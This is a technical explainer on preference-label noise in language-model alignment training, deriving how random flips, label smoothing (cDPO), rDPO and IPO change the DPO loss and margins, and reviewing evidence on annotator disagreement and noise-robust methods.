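# Can corrupted preference labels act as useful regularization in alignment training?

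## How preference labels train a language model, and what it means to corrupt them

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it answer questions helpfully, so developers add a stage called alignment training. In this stage, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one with a preference label. Training on these labels makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones.

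Many preference labels are wrong, or at least contestable. Researchers usually respond by cleaning the data. But some amount of error, or a training method designed to allow for wrong labels, might act as regularization, which is any restraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on new cases. Whether this works with preference labels depends on what a label does during training, what makes a label wrong, and how researchers measure the result.

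### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The marked response (the winner) is $y_w$, and the other is $y_l$. A label flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ without changing either response's text. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of pairs whose labels are flipped.

A single label carries one bit. To get from single bits to a graded measure of quality, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a number, the reward $r$, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

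$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, some labels will therefore favor the worse response, and this happens more often when the two responses are close in reward.

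The older route from labels to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes it in three steps. Contractors first wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields many pairs per ranking, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the winner of each pair. The reward model minimizes the average over all pairs of

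$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. If the winner scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.13, and flipping the label raises it to 2.13 for the same scores.

In the last step the language model writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Pushed too far, this produces overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model of the first step, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Leaving out some details, the language model $\pi$ maximizes

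$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution over responses lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution:

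$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term with $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute cheaply, cancels. What remains is a score $s$ for each response, a margin $m$ between the two scores, and a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two language models:

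$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad m = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

The margin $m$ measures how much more training has raised the winner's probability than the loser's. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so pairs that the model ranks against their labels get the largest weights.

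How far the probabilities ought to move is a question with a definite answer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive it for a perfectly optimized model. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

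With $\beta = 0.1$ and three in four raters preferring the winner, the ratio grows by a factor of $3^{10}$, about 59,000. If the raters are unanimous, it grows without limit. Most datasets record only one rater's label or the majority's choice, so the loss treats nearly every pair as if its raters were unanimous. The lack of a finite optimum for these pairs is perhaps the clearest reason to look for a way to limit the ratio.

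### Two measures of success

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept out of training) that a model ranks the same way as the labels. Win rate evaluates the text a model writes rather than its rankings of given texts. It is the share of prompts on which a human or AI judge prefers the model's response to another model's.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. The prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The held-out pair contains a good short answer, labeled as better, and a bad one. The opponent always writes the same middling answer. Two trained models, M and N, distribute their probability as follows.

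| Text | Judge's verdict against the opponent | Probability under M | Probability under N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blot it and soak it in cold salted water (labelled better) | win | 4% | 4% |
| Rub it hard with hot water (labelled worse) | loss | 1% | 5% |
| A long apology that never reaches the stain | loss | 95% | 0% |
| A complete method, step by step | win | 0% | 91% |

Model M ranks the pair correctly, so its preference accuracy is 100%, but it wins 4% of the time. Model N ranks the pair incorrectly, so its accuracy is 0%, but it wins 95% of the time. The pair doesn't include the text that either model mostly writes.

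Zhang and Ranganath (2025) generalize this point in *Preference learning made easy*. They require an evaluation to increase with the probability that people prefer a response, and to weight prompts, responses and competing responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate meets both requirements, up to an order-preserving rescaling of the preference probabilities. Preference accuracy fails the weighting requirement because the model may hardly ever produce the responses in a held-out pair.

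Some papers compute accuracy from the raw probabilities of the two texts. Others use the sign of the DPO margin, which counts a pair as correct if training raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, even if the loser is still more probable. Using raw probabilities, Chen and colleagues found that a range of well-known preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets.

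### What counts as a corrupted label

The simplest corruption is the random flip, which swaps the preferred and rejected responses in each pair with the same probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of their content. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. It is convenient because an experimenter can set the rate exactly.

Human mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own flip probability, which they estimate from the responses' length, their perplexity (roughly, how improbable a language model finds the text), and the reward margin. Long or convoluted answers are harder to read, so people make more mistakes when judging them.

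Close calls are the most important case of flips that depend on the pair. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate them with an artificial annotator that picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in "gold" reward, which stands in for the truth, and $\gamma$ is a temperature. At $\gamma = 1$, a difference of 3 produces a wrong label 5% of the time, and a difference of 0.2 does so 45% of the time. When they discarded pairs without a confident winner, the flip rate among the remaining pairs fell if flips were concentrated in close calls, and stayed the same if they were random.

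The word "noise" is also ambiguous for close calls. At $\gamma = 1$ the artificial annotator is the Bradley-Terry model, so its labels are the kind that the loss assumes. Gao and colleagues nevertheless count every label that contradicts the gold reward as noisy. Going by the temperatures they report for each noise rate, they would count 20–25% of Bradley-Terry labels as noisy on their summarization data and 25–30% on their dialogue data, even though none of these labels is corrupted.

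A forced choice between two equally good responses is the limiting case. Neither label is correct, so a flip replaces one arbitrary label with another. Annotators of text usually cannot declare a tie, as Gao and colleagues note, and AI judges may rarely do so even when they can. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties. It reversed the human preference 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that scores answers by the pieces of information they contain.

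Labels can also be corrupted deliberately. Xu and colleagues mention malicious alteration of annotations as one source of noise. A poisoner chooses which pairs to alter to steer the model, so this is a security problem with little relevance to regularization.

### How often people disagree

Papers on noisy preferences commonly state that 20–40% of labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues cite seven earlier works for this range, including one by Gao and colleagues, who list their sources in a table. Only one entry in the table concerns human labels. There, Gao and colleagues attribute a noise rate of 19–37% to crowd workers, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The other entries describe AI judges or reward models.

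The 2023 paper does not report a flip rate. Its 58 human labellers were mostly graduate students, whom it describes as more skilled than average crowd workers. Pairs of labellers agreed on 81% of comparisons with ties excluded and 63% with ties included. The 19–37% range comes from subtracting these agreement rates from 100%.

The rate at which two labellers disagree differs from the rate at which either one errs. If each labeller independently departs from the correct answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the two disagree when exactly one departs, which has probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. A disagreement rate of 19% then implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 11%. If errors cluster in close calls, the average error rate can be higher, up to 19%. That upper limit describes labellers who always agree on most pairs and choose at random on the rest, where there is no right answer. The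 37% figure includes cases in which one person saw a tie and the other did not, and these are not reversed preferences.

Other measurements of agreement depend heavily on the task. Labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with each other on 72% of pairs in the training data. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversight rather than settled taste, though some people may simply have given way in discussion. Training labellers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other 73% of the time.

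Later figures vary even more. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 prompts, with ties allowed as an answer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, look instead at whether one person's answers agree with each other. In two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 19.9% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of the 673 in PluriHarms. These rates resemble the familiar 20–40% only by coincidence,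 because they count shifts in a rating, and a shift reverses a preference only if it moves the response's rating past its competitor's.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had rated the same text more than once. One annotator scored a stock reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 57% of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no opinion. The 57% applies only to this small set of known inconsistencies, not to all labels.

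The PluriHarms finding about the direction of annotators' errors probably matters more here. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Errors that lean one way do not average out, and a uniform flip rate describes them badly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also gives evidence against uniform noise in the related task of sorting texts into categories, where AI models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about.

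Some disagreement among annotators is not error, because a label that one person would dispute may accurately record another person's view. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats differences among annotators and noise as separate problems of data quality.

### Three claims about a benefit

The statement that noise helps alignment training can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

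The corruption claim is that adding flips to the labels, with the method held fixed, improves the model. Of the three claims, only this one is about a benefit from the corruption itself. Testing it requires training on one dataset with one loss at several flip rates, including zero, repeating the runs with different random seeds, and measuring win rate with a judge that the flips do not affect. Even a clear gain might not require corruption, because flips weaken the training signal, and a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop might do the same without spoiling any data. The unflipped runs therefore need careful tuning of their own.

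Gao and colleagues used nearly this design, with plain DPO, flip rates up to 50%, and five to ten runs per setting. The win rate fell as the flip rate rose. Because their labels come from the gold reward, the condition with no flips has no label errors. With human labels, the "clean" condition already contains an unknown number of errors, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding more.

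The softening claim concerns methods that keep every label unchanged and alter the target or the loss. Label smoothing, for example, trains towards $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1 for the labelled preference. DPO with label smoothing is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. Testing the claim requires training with both losses on the same labels, each at its best settings, and comparing the text the models write. If the softened loss did better, that would suggest that hard targets are too confident, which could be true even if every flipped label did harm. In one such comparison, by Liang and colleagues, cDPO without added flips had a lower win rate than plain DPO in five of six combinations of model and dataset, although in one of the five the DPO score came from a published model and not from a matching run.

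The robustness claim compares different methods on different data: a noise-robust method trained on flipped labels beats plain DPO trained on unflipped ones. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, is a good illustration. It reduces the weight of pairs that strongly contradict the model, discards the fifth of the pairs with the highest loss, and adds new pairs built from the model's own responses. These are the win rates (in %) of Mistral-7B against reference summaries of Reddit posts:

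| Method | No added flips | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.0 | 49.6 |
| ROPO | 79.0 | 75.8 |

ROPO scores 79.0 without added flips and 75.8 with them, so its gain over the clean-data score of 63.0 comes from the method, and the flips reduce that gain. Comparing only 75.8 with 63.0 could suggest that corrupted data beat clean data. A paper that makes the robustness claim therefore also has to report the robust method's score on unflipped labels, so that readers can tell whether the corruption contributed anything.

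In some of the same experiments, ROPO scored slightly higher with flipped labels than without. With Llama-2-7B on the same summarization task, its win rate was 79.2% with 40% of labels flipped and 78.8% with none flipped. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the 0.4-point difference doesn't support the claim that corrupting labels helps.

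## What flipped and smoothed labels do to the training loss

Flipping preference labels at random produces the same training loss, on average, as label smoothing, even though flipping makes some labels false and smoothing leaves them all unchanged. A short derivation shows this, and also shows how wrong labels constrain a model.

### The average loss under random flips

Write the plain DPO loss for a pair with margin $m$ as $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the sign of the margin, so the loss on the flipped pair is $\ell(-m)$. The two losses differ by exactly the margin:

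$$\ell(-m) = \log(1+e^{m}) = m + \log(1+e^{-m}) = \ell(m) + m$$

If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The left side is the cDPO loss, which weights the two possible labels by $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ without changing any labels in the data. The right side is the same loss written as the plain DPO loss plus a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the margin.

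*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper. PyTorch now publishes code that computes exactly this formula through a setting called `label_smoothing`.

### Where training stops

The derivative of the averaged loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[\ell(m) + \varepsilon m\big] = \sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

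It is negative while the model gives the labelled preference a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and positive above that. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cDPO loss is minimized at a margin of about 2.2. Plain DPO has $\varepsilon = 0$, so its derivative is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative at every finite margin. A pair that always carries the same label therefore has a finite optimal margin under cDPO but not under DPO.

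The limit is loose. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2.2 lets the winner's probability grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, relative to the loser's. A short training run may end long before most pairs reach the limit.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) had identified the missing optimum as a weakness of DPO. A unanimous preference drives the rejected response's probability to zero however large the weight on the KL penalty, and small samples make unanimity common. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent raters will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). The paper adds that ordinary RLHF may suffer less, because in practice the reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous labels perfectly.

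Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let $h = m/\beta$ be the log-probability ratio of winner to loser, relative to the reference model. IPO minimizes

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Every pair has the same target margin, $m = 1/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the winner's relative probability grows by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, a much tighter limit than cDPO's at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. cDPO would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.38 to stop at the same margin.

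Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the difference between DPO and IPO with three possible responses and one recorded comparison for each pair. For every KL weight they tried, DPO moved all the probability to the response that had won both its comparisons, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as the weight increased. Mitchell's *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO* links cDPO to IPO in its title, and both methods set a finite target for each pair.

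A finite margin does not fix either response's own probability. If training makes both responses a thousand times less probable, the margin stays the same, and the lost probability goes to texts that nobody has compared. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimization problem whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. At the optimum of that problem, a response in the dataset keeps at most 37% of its reference probability unless its reward exceeds that of every response outside the dataset. They also show that the finding that both responses tend to lose probability extends to IPO and cDPO. The penalty on the margin therefore restrains the model less than a KL penalty on everything it writes would, because it limits only how far the probabilities of two given responses move apart.

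### How sampled flips differ from smoothing

At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair pushes its winner up with weight 1/2. Random flips make a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs push in the wrong direction, which lowers the average weight to $(1-2\varepsilon)/2$. At this stage, flips resemble a lower learning rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the model learns from the average pair at 60% of the normal speed.

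The resemblance to a lower learning rate weakens as the margin grows. For a pair whose correct label is certain, the average gradient under flips is the plain DPO gradient multiplied by $1 - \varepsilon(1+e^m)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 0.80 at a margin of 0, 0.63 at 1 and 0.16 at 2, and it turns negative beyond 2.2. With a lower learning rate, the factor would be the same at every margin. The slowing also depends on the optimizer. Adam, which is common in this work, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so it cancels most of a uniform shrinkage. Smoothing shrinks the gradients uniformly at the start of training, so it may hardly slow a model trained with Adam. Sampled flips leave each pair's gradient at full size but reverse some of them, so more of the slowing should remain in small batches.

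Flips also add randomness to the gradient. The coefficient that multiplies the gradient of the margin is $\sigma(m) - 1$ if the label is intact and $\sigma(m)$ if it is flipped. These values differ by 1, so the variance of the coefficient is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ at every margin. Smoothing always uses the weighted average of the two values, so it adds no variance. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a margin of 0, the average coefficient has size 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so a single pair is weak evidence of the right direction. Averaging over a batch of 64 similar pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.05.

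The equality with cDPO holds on average over flips, so it matters when the labels are flipped. If an experimenter draws new flips each time a pair comes up, the model has no fixed label to memorize, because the same pair appears with both labels. If the experimenter instead flips some labels once and trains on the altered dataset, a model with enough capacity can memorize the flipped labels over several epochs (passes through the data). The loss on a flipped pair is then plain DPO with the wrong winner, so the pair's margin has no finite optimum and decreases toward minus infinity.

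In a single epoch the model sees each pair once, so fixed flips and flips redrawn on each pass are equivalent. Many experiments are close to this case. For example, Chowdhury and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs on a set of 10,000, which is 1.6 epochs. Results from such runs do not show what fixed flips would do over ten epochs.

### Compressed margins

So far the correct label was certain. Suppose instead that a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, so that the true margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. After random flips, the share of labels in its favor is

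$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

With unlimited data and a model that can fit each pair, DPO converges to the margin $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ rises with $p$ and stays on the same side of 50% as $p$, so the better response still has a positive margin, but a smaller one than it would with clean labels.

| True margin | After 10% flips | After 20% flips | After 40% flips |
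|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Flips multiply small margins by a factor close to $1-2\varepsilon$ and shrink large ones more. At 20% flips, a margin of 0.5 keeps 59% of its size and a margin of 5 keeps 27%. A larger $\beta$, by contrast, would shrink the log-probability ratios of all pairs by the same factor. In IPO, the optimal margin for a pair is $p - 1/2$, and flips multiply it by exactly $1-2\varepsilon$.

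The pattern depends on the flips being uniform. Suppose annotators get 40% of labels wrong when the true margin is 0.5 but only 2% when it is 5. The margins then shrink to 0.10 and 3.61, so close calls lose most of their margin while clear cases keep most of theirs. Human errors probably look more like this, so an experiment with uniform flips restrains the model most on the pairs people are least likely to mislabel.

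Smoothing compresses margins in the same way. If 20% of the labels are already flipped and the developer applies cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the flips reduce a true margin of 2 to 0.99, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.56. On average, smoothing has the same effect as a second round of flips, so it does not correct the data for the flips already there.

The calculation above makes the strong assumption of unlimited data, and it predicts that flipped labels don't change the ranking. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained small reward models for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With the logistic loss, the share of test pairs ranked correctly fell from 89.8% without flips to 80.8% with 10% of labels flipped and 58.3% with 40%. This drop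 must come from limited data and imperfect fitting, and memorization is a likely cause after 100 passes over the same wrong labels. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, avoid assuming unlimited data by analyzing a finite number of training steps. They describe how generalization declines with the noise rate for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO.

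### Undoing the shrinkage

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a loss whose average over flips equals the clean DPO loss. Call it $\hat\ell$. It has to satisfy one equation for the original label and one for its reverse:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat\ell(-m)$. The solution is the rDPO loss:

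$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

rDPO rewards larger margins, whereas cDPO penalizes them. At a margin of 0, each pair has a weight of $\frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}$ instead of the 1/2 it has in standard DPO, which is 0.83 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Flipped pairs push in the wrong direction with the same weight, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.83 = 0.5$, the value for clean data. With unlimited data, the optimum satisfies $\sigma(m) = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which inverts the formula for $q$ and recovers the true $p$.

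The correction multiplies the variance of the gradient coefficient by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 when 40% are. Chowdhury and colleagues show for a simplified class of models that rDPO needs more samples than DPO does on clean labels, by about the same factor.

rDPO also restrains the margin less than plain DPO does. On a pair whose label never changes, the slope of the rDPO loss is always steeper than $-\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the loss keeps pushing the margin up and falls without limit. Under plain DPO, the push weakens toward zero as the margin grows. When each pair in a dataset has one fixed label, rDPO relies on similar pairs with opposite labels to hold the margins down, and this fails if the model can memorize individual pairs. The margins also depend on the assumed flip rate. The next table shows the margin at which each method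 settles with unlimited data, for a true margin of 2 and with cDPO and rDPO set to $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Margin without flips | Margin with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\ell(m)$ | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| cDPO | $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$ | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| rDPO | $\ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} m$ | no limit | 2.00 |
| IPO | $\frac{1}{\beta^2}\big(m - \frac12\big)^2$ | 0.38 | 0.23 |

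If no labels are flipped, rDPO at this setting increases the margin between the two responses without limit, because the 12% of people who prefer the other response is smaller than the error rate it is set to correct for. rDPO is thus the opposite of a regularizer. If it beats DPO on some dataset, it probably does so by removing an effect of noise, and the result is evidence against the idea that compressed margins are good for the model.

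Another correction is to maximize the likelihood of the noisy labels directly, with the loss $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$. Its average differs from the clean DPO loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues raise as an objection, but that average is still smallest where the predicted share of noisy labels equals $q$, which again means $\sigma(m) = p$. When the model strongly contradicts a label, the gradient fades towards zero, so that label changes the model less than it would under rDPO.

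### When keeping the order is enough

If flips compress the margins between responses but preserve their order, the order alone still guarantees some improvement. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a learned reward $r$ ranks all responses to a prompt as the true reward does, the policy that maximizes $r$ with a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference model. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Better responses get larger factors, so probability moves to them from worse ones.

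The theorem requires that the reference model give every response some probability and that at least two responses differ in quality. It guarantees that the policy improves on the reference model, but not that it is as good as a policy trained on clean labels. A policy with heavily compressed margins may improve very little.

Nishimori and colleagues use the theorem to support symmetric losses, for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-z)$. Averaging a symmetric loss over flips gives

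$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

For the sigmoid loss, $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is constant, so flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$ at every margin $m$ and leaves the optimum unchanged. On average, this is exactly equivalent to lowering the learning rate by the same factor. The equivalence doesn't hold for the logistic loss, because $\ell(m) + \ell(-m) = 2\ell(m) + m$ depends on the margin. In the experiment with digits, accuracy fell less with the sigmoid loss than with the logistic loss, from 91.2% without flips to 68.8% with 40% of the labels flipped.

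The drawback of symmetric losses is that they discard the size of the reward differences. If 60% of people prefer a response, training with the sigmoid loss keeps increasing its margin, just as it would if 99% did. Flipping labels does not shrink these margins or set a point where they stop growing. Whether random flips restrain a model therefore depends on the loss, and a restraint found with DPO may not appear with another method. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee assumes unlimited data and flips that do not depend on the responses.

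A toy problem in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests that accurate margins can even be a disadvantage. It has 100 possible actions with steadily rising rewards, and the training data cluster around two of them, one with a low reward. In this problem, cDPO trains towards the estimated share of people who prefer each action. It fits the preference data accurately, but its most probable action lies in the low-reward cluster, because the differences in reward are too small to outweigh how often that cluster appears in the data. DPO treats each preference as certain, which exaggerates the differences, and it puts more probability on high-reward actions.

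The paper's method, GDPO, replaces $m$ in the DPO loss with $(2\hat p - 1)m$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated share. A pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ has no influence under GDPO, whereas cDPO gives it a target margin of 0, so training pushes the two responses back toward their reference probability ratio. For any $\hat p$ above 0.5, GDPO slows the growth of the margin but does not cap it. One toy problem is weak evidence about language models, but it shows one way compression could harm the text a model produces.

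### Can a biased target give a better gradient?

The strongest theoretical case for smoothing rests on the noise in uncorrupted labels. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) starts from the fact that a single label is a noisy sample of what people prefer. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the ideal gradient coefficient is $\sigma(m) - 0.7$. One label gives $\sigma(m) - 1$ with probability 0.7 and $\sigma(m) - 0$ with probability 0.3. These values average to the ideal coefficient, but each is far from it.

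Let $\alpha$ be the amount of smoothing, so that the label produces a target of $1-\alpha$ or $\alpha$ instead of 1 or 0. The average target is $p + \alpha(1-2p)$, which misses $p$ by $\alpha(1-2p)$. The two targets lie $1-2\alpha$ apart, so their variance is $p(1-p)(1-2\alpha)^2$. The expected squared error of the coefficient is the squared bias plus the variance:

$$E(\alpha) = \alpha^2(1-2p)^2 + p(1-p)(1-2\alpha)^2$$

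Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha\,[(1-2p)^2 + 4p(1-p)] = 2p(1-p)$. The bracket equals 1, so the best smoothing is

$$\alpha^* = 2p(1-p) = 2p - 2p^2$$

For $p = 0.7$, the best smoothing level is 0.42, which cuts the squared error from 0.21 to 0.034. That looks like a large gain from a very soft target. The best level rises from zero when the preference is certain to a maximum of 0.5 when it is evenly split, at which point both labels give the same gradient.

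The calculation is correct for one example, but models learn from many. If training averages the gradients from $n$ similar pairs with independent labels, the variance falls to $1/n$ of its single-pair value, but the bias doesn't change because it is the same in every pair.

| Similar pairs averaged | Squared error without smoothing | Squared error with $\alpha = 0.42$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.034 |
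| 8 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| 64 | 0.003 | 0.028 |

With eight or more pairs, the unsmoothed labels give the better gradient. The best amount of smoothing for $p = 0.7$ falls to 0.17 with ten pairs and 0.02 with a hundred. A model trained to the optimum with $\alpha = 0.42$ would predict a preference of 53% instead of 70%, and its margin would be 0.13 instead of 0.85.

It is hard to say how many pairs in a real dataset count as similar. A model may learn the same thing about clarity or tone from two prompts on different subjects, and then their label errors average out. For features that appear in only a handful of pairs, some smoothing could help. The argument therefore supports a little smoothing when data are scarce, but much less than the formula for a single example suggests. Huang and colleagues list the difficulty of extending the analysis to larger batches as a limitation.

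In simulated logistic regression, with 50 training examples in 20 dimensions and 1,000 examples in 200 or 500 dimensions, smoothing by the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. The formula $2p-2p^2$ gave the loss with lower variance. However, both rules used the true $p$ of every example, which is not available in ordinary training. The amount of smoothing depended on how close $p$ was to 1/2, so the gain could come from training the model with that extra information.

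For language models, where $p$ is unknown, Huang and colleagues group pairs by how confident the model's prediction is, then smooth each group by the share of its past labels that contradicted the model. At the theoretical optimum of this method, a true preference of 70% becomes 58%, and 95% becomes 90.5%. The margins fall from 0.85 to 0.32 and from 2.94 to 2.25. Both this method and constant smoothing are called label smoothing, but this one shrinks the margins of close calls the most proportionally, while constant smoothing shrinks those of clear cases the most. A unanimous preference gets no smoothing and again has no finite optimum.

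### Names that clash

The names of these losses are unreliable. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, γ-PO, with rDPO, for which it cites Chowdhury and colleagues, but the formula it gives is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$, which is cDPO. The same positive sign appears in a later section that derives a connection between γ-PO and "rDPO", so that result is about label smoothing. It is unclear from the formula which loss produced the scores in the paper's rDPO rows. Those scores are hard to use as evidence for either loss, because cDPO compresses margins and rDPO expands them.

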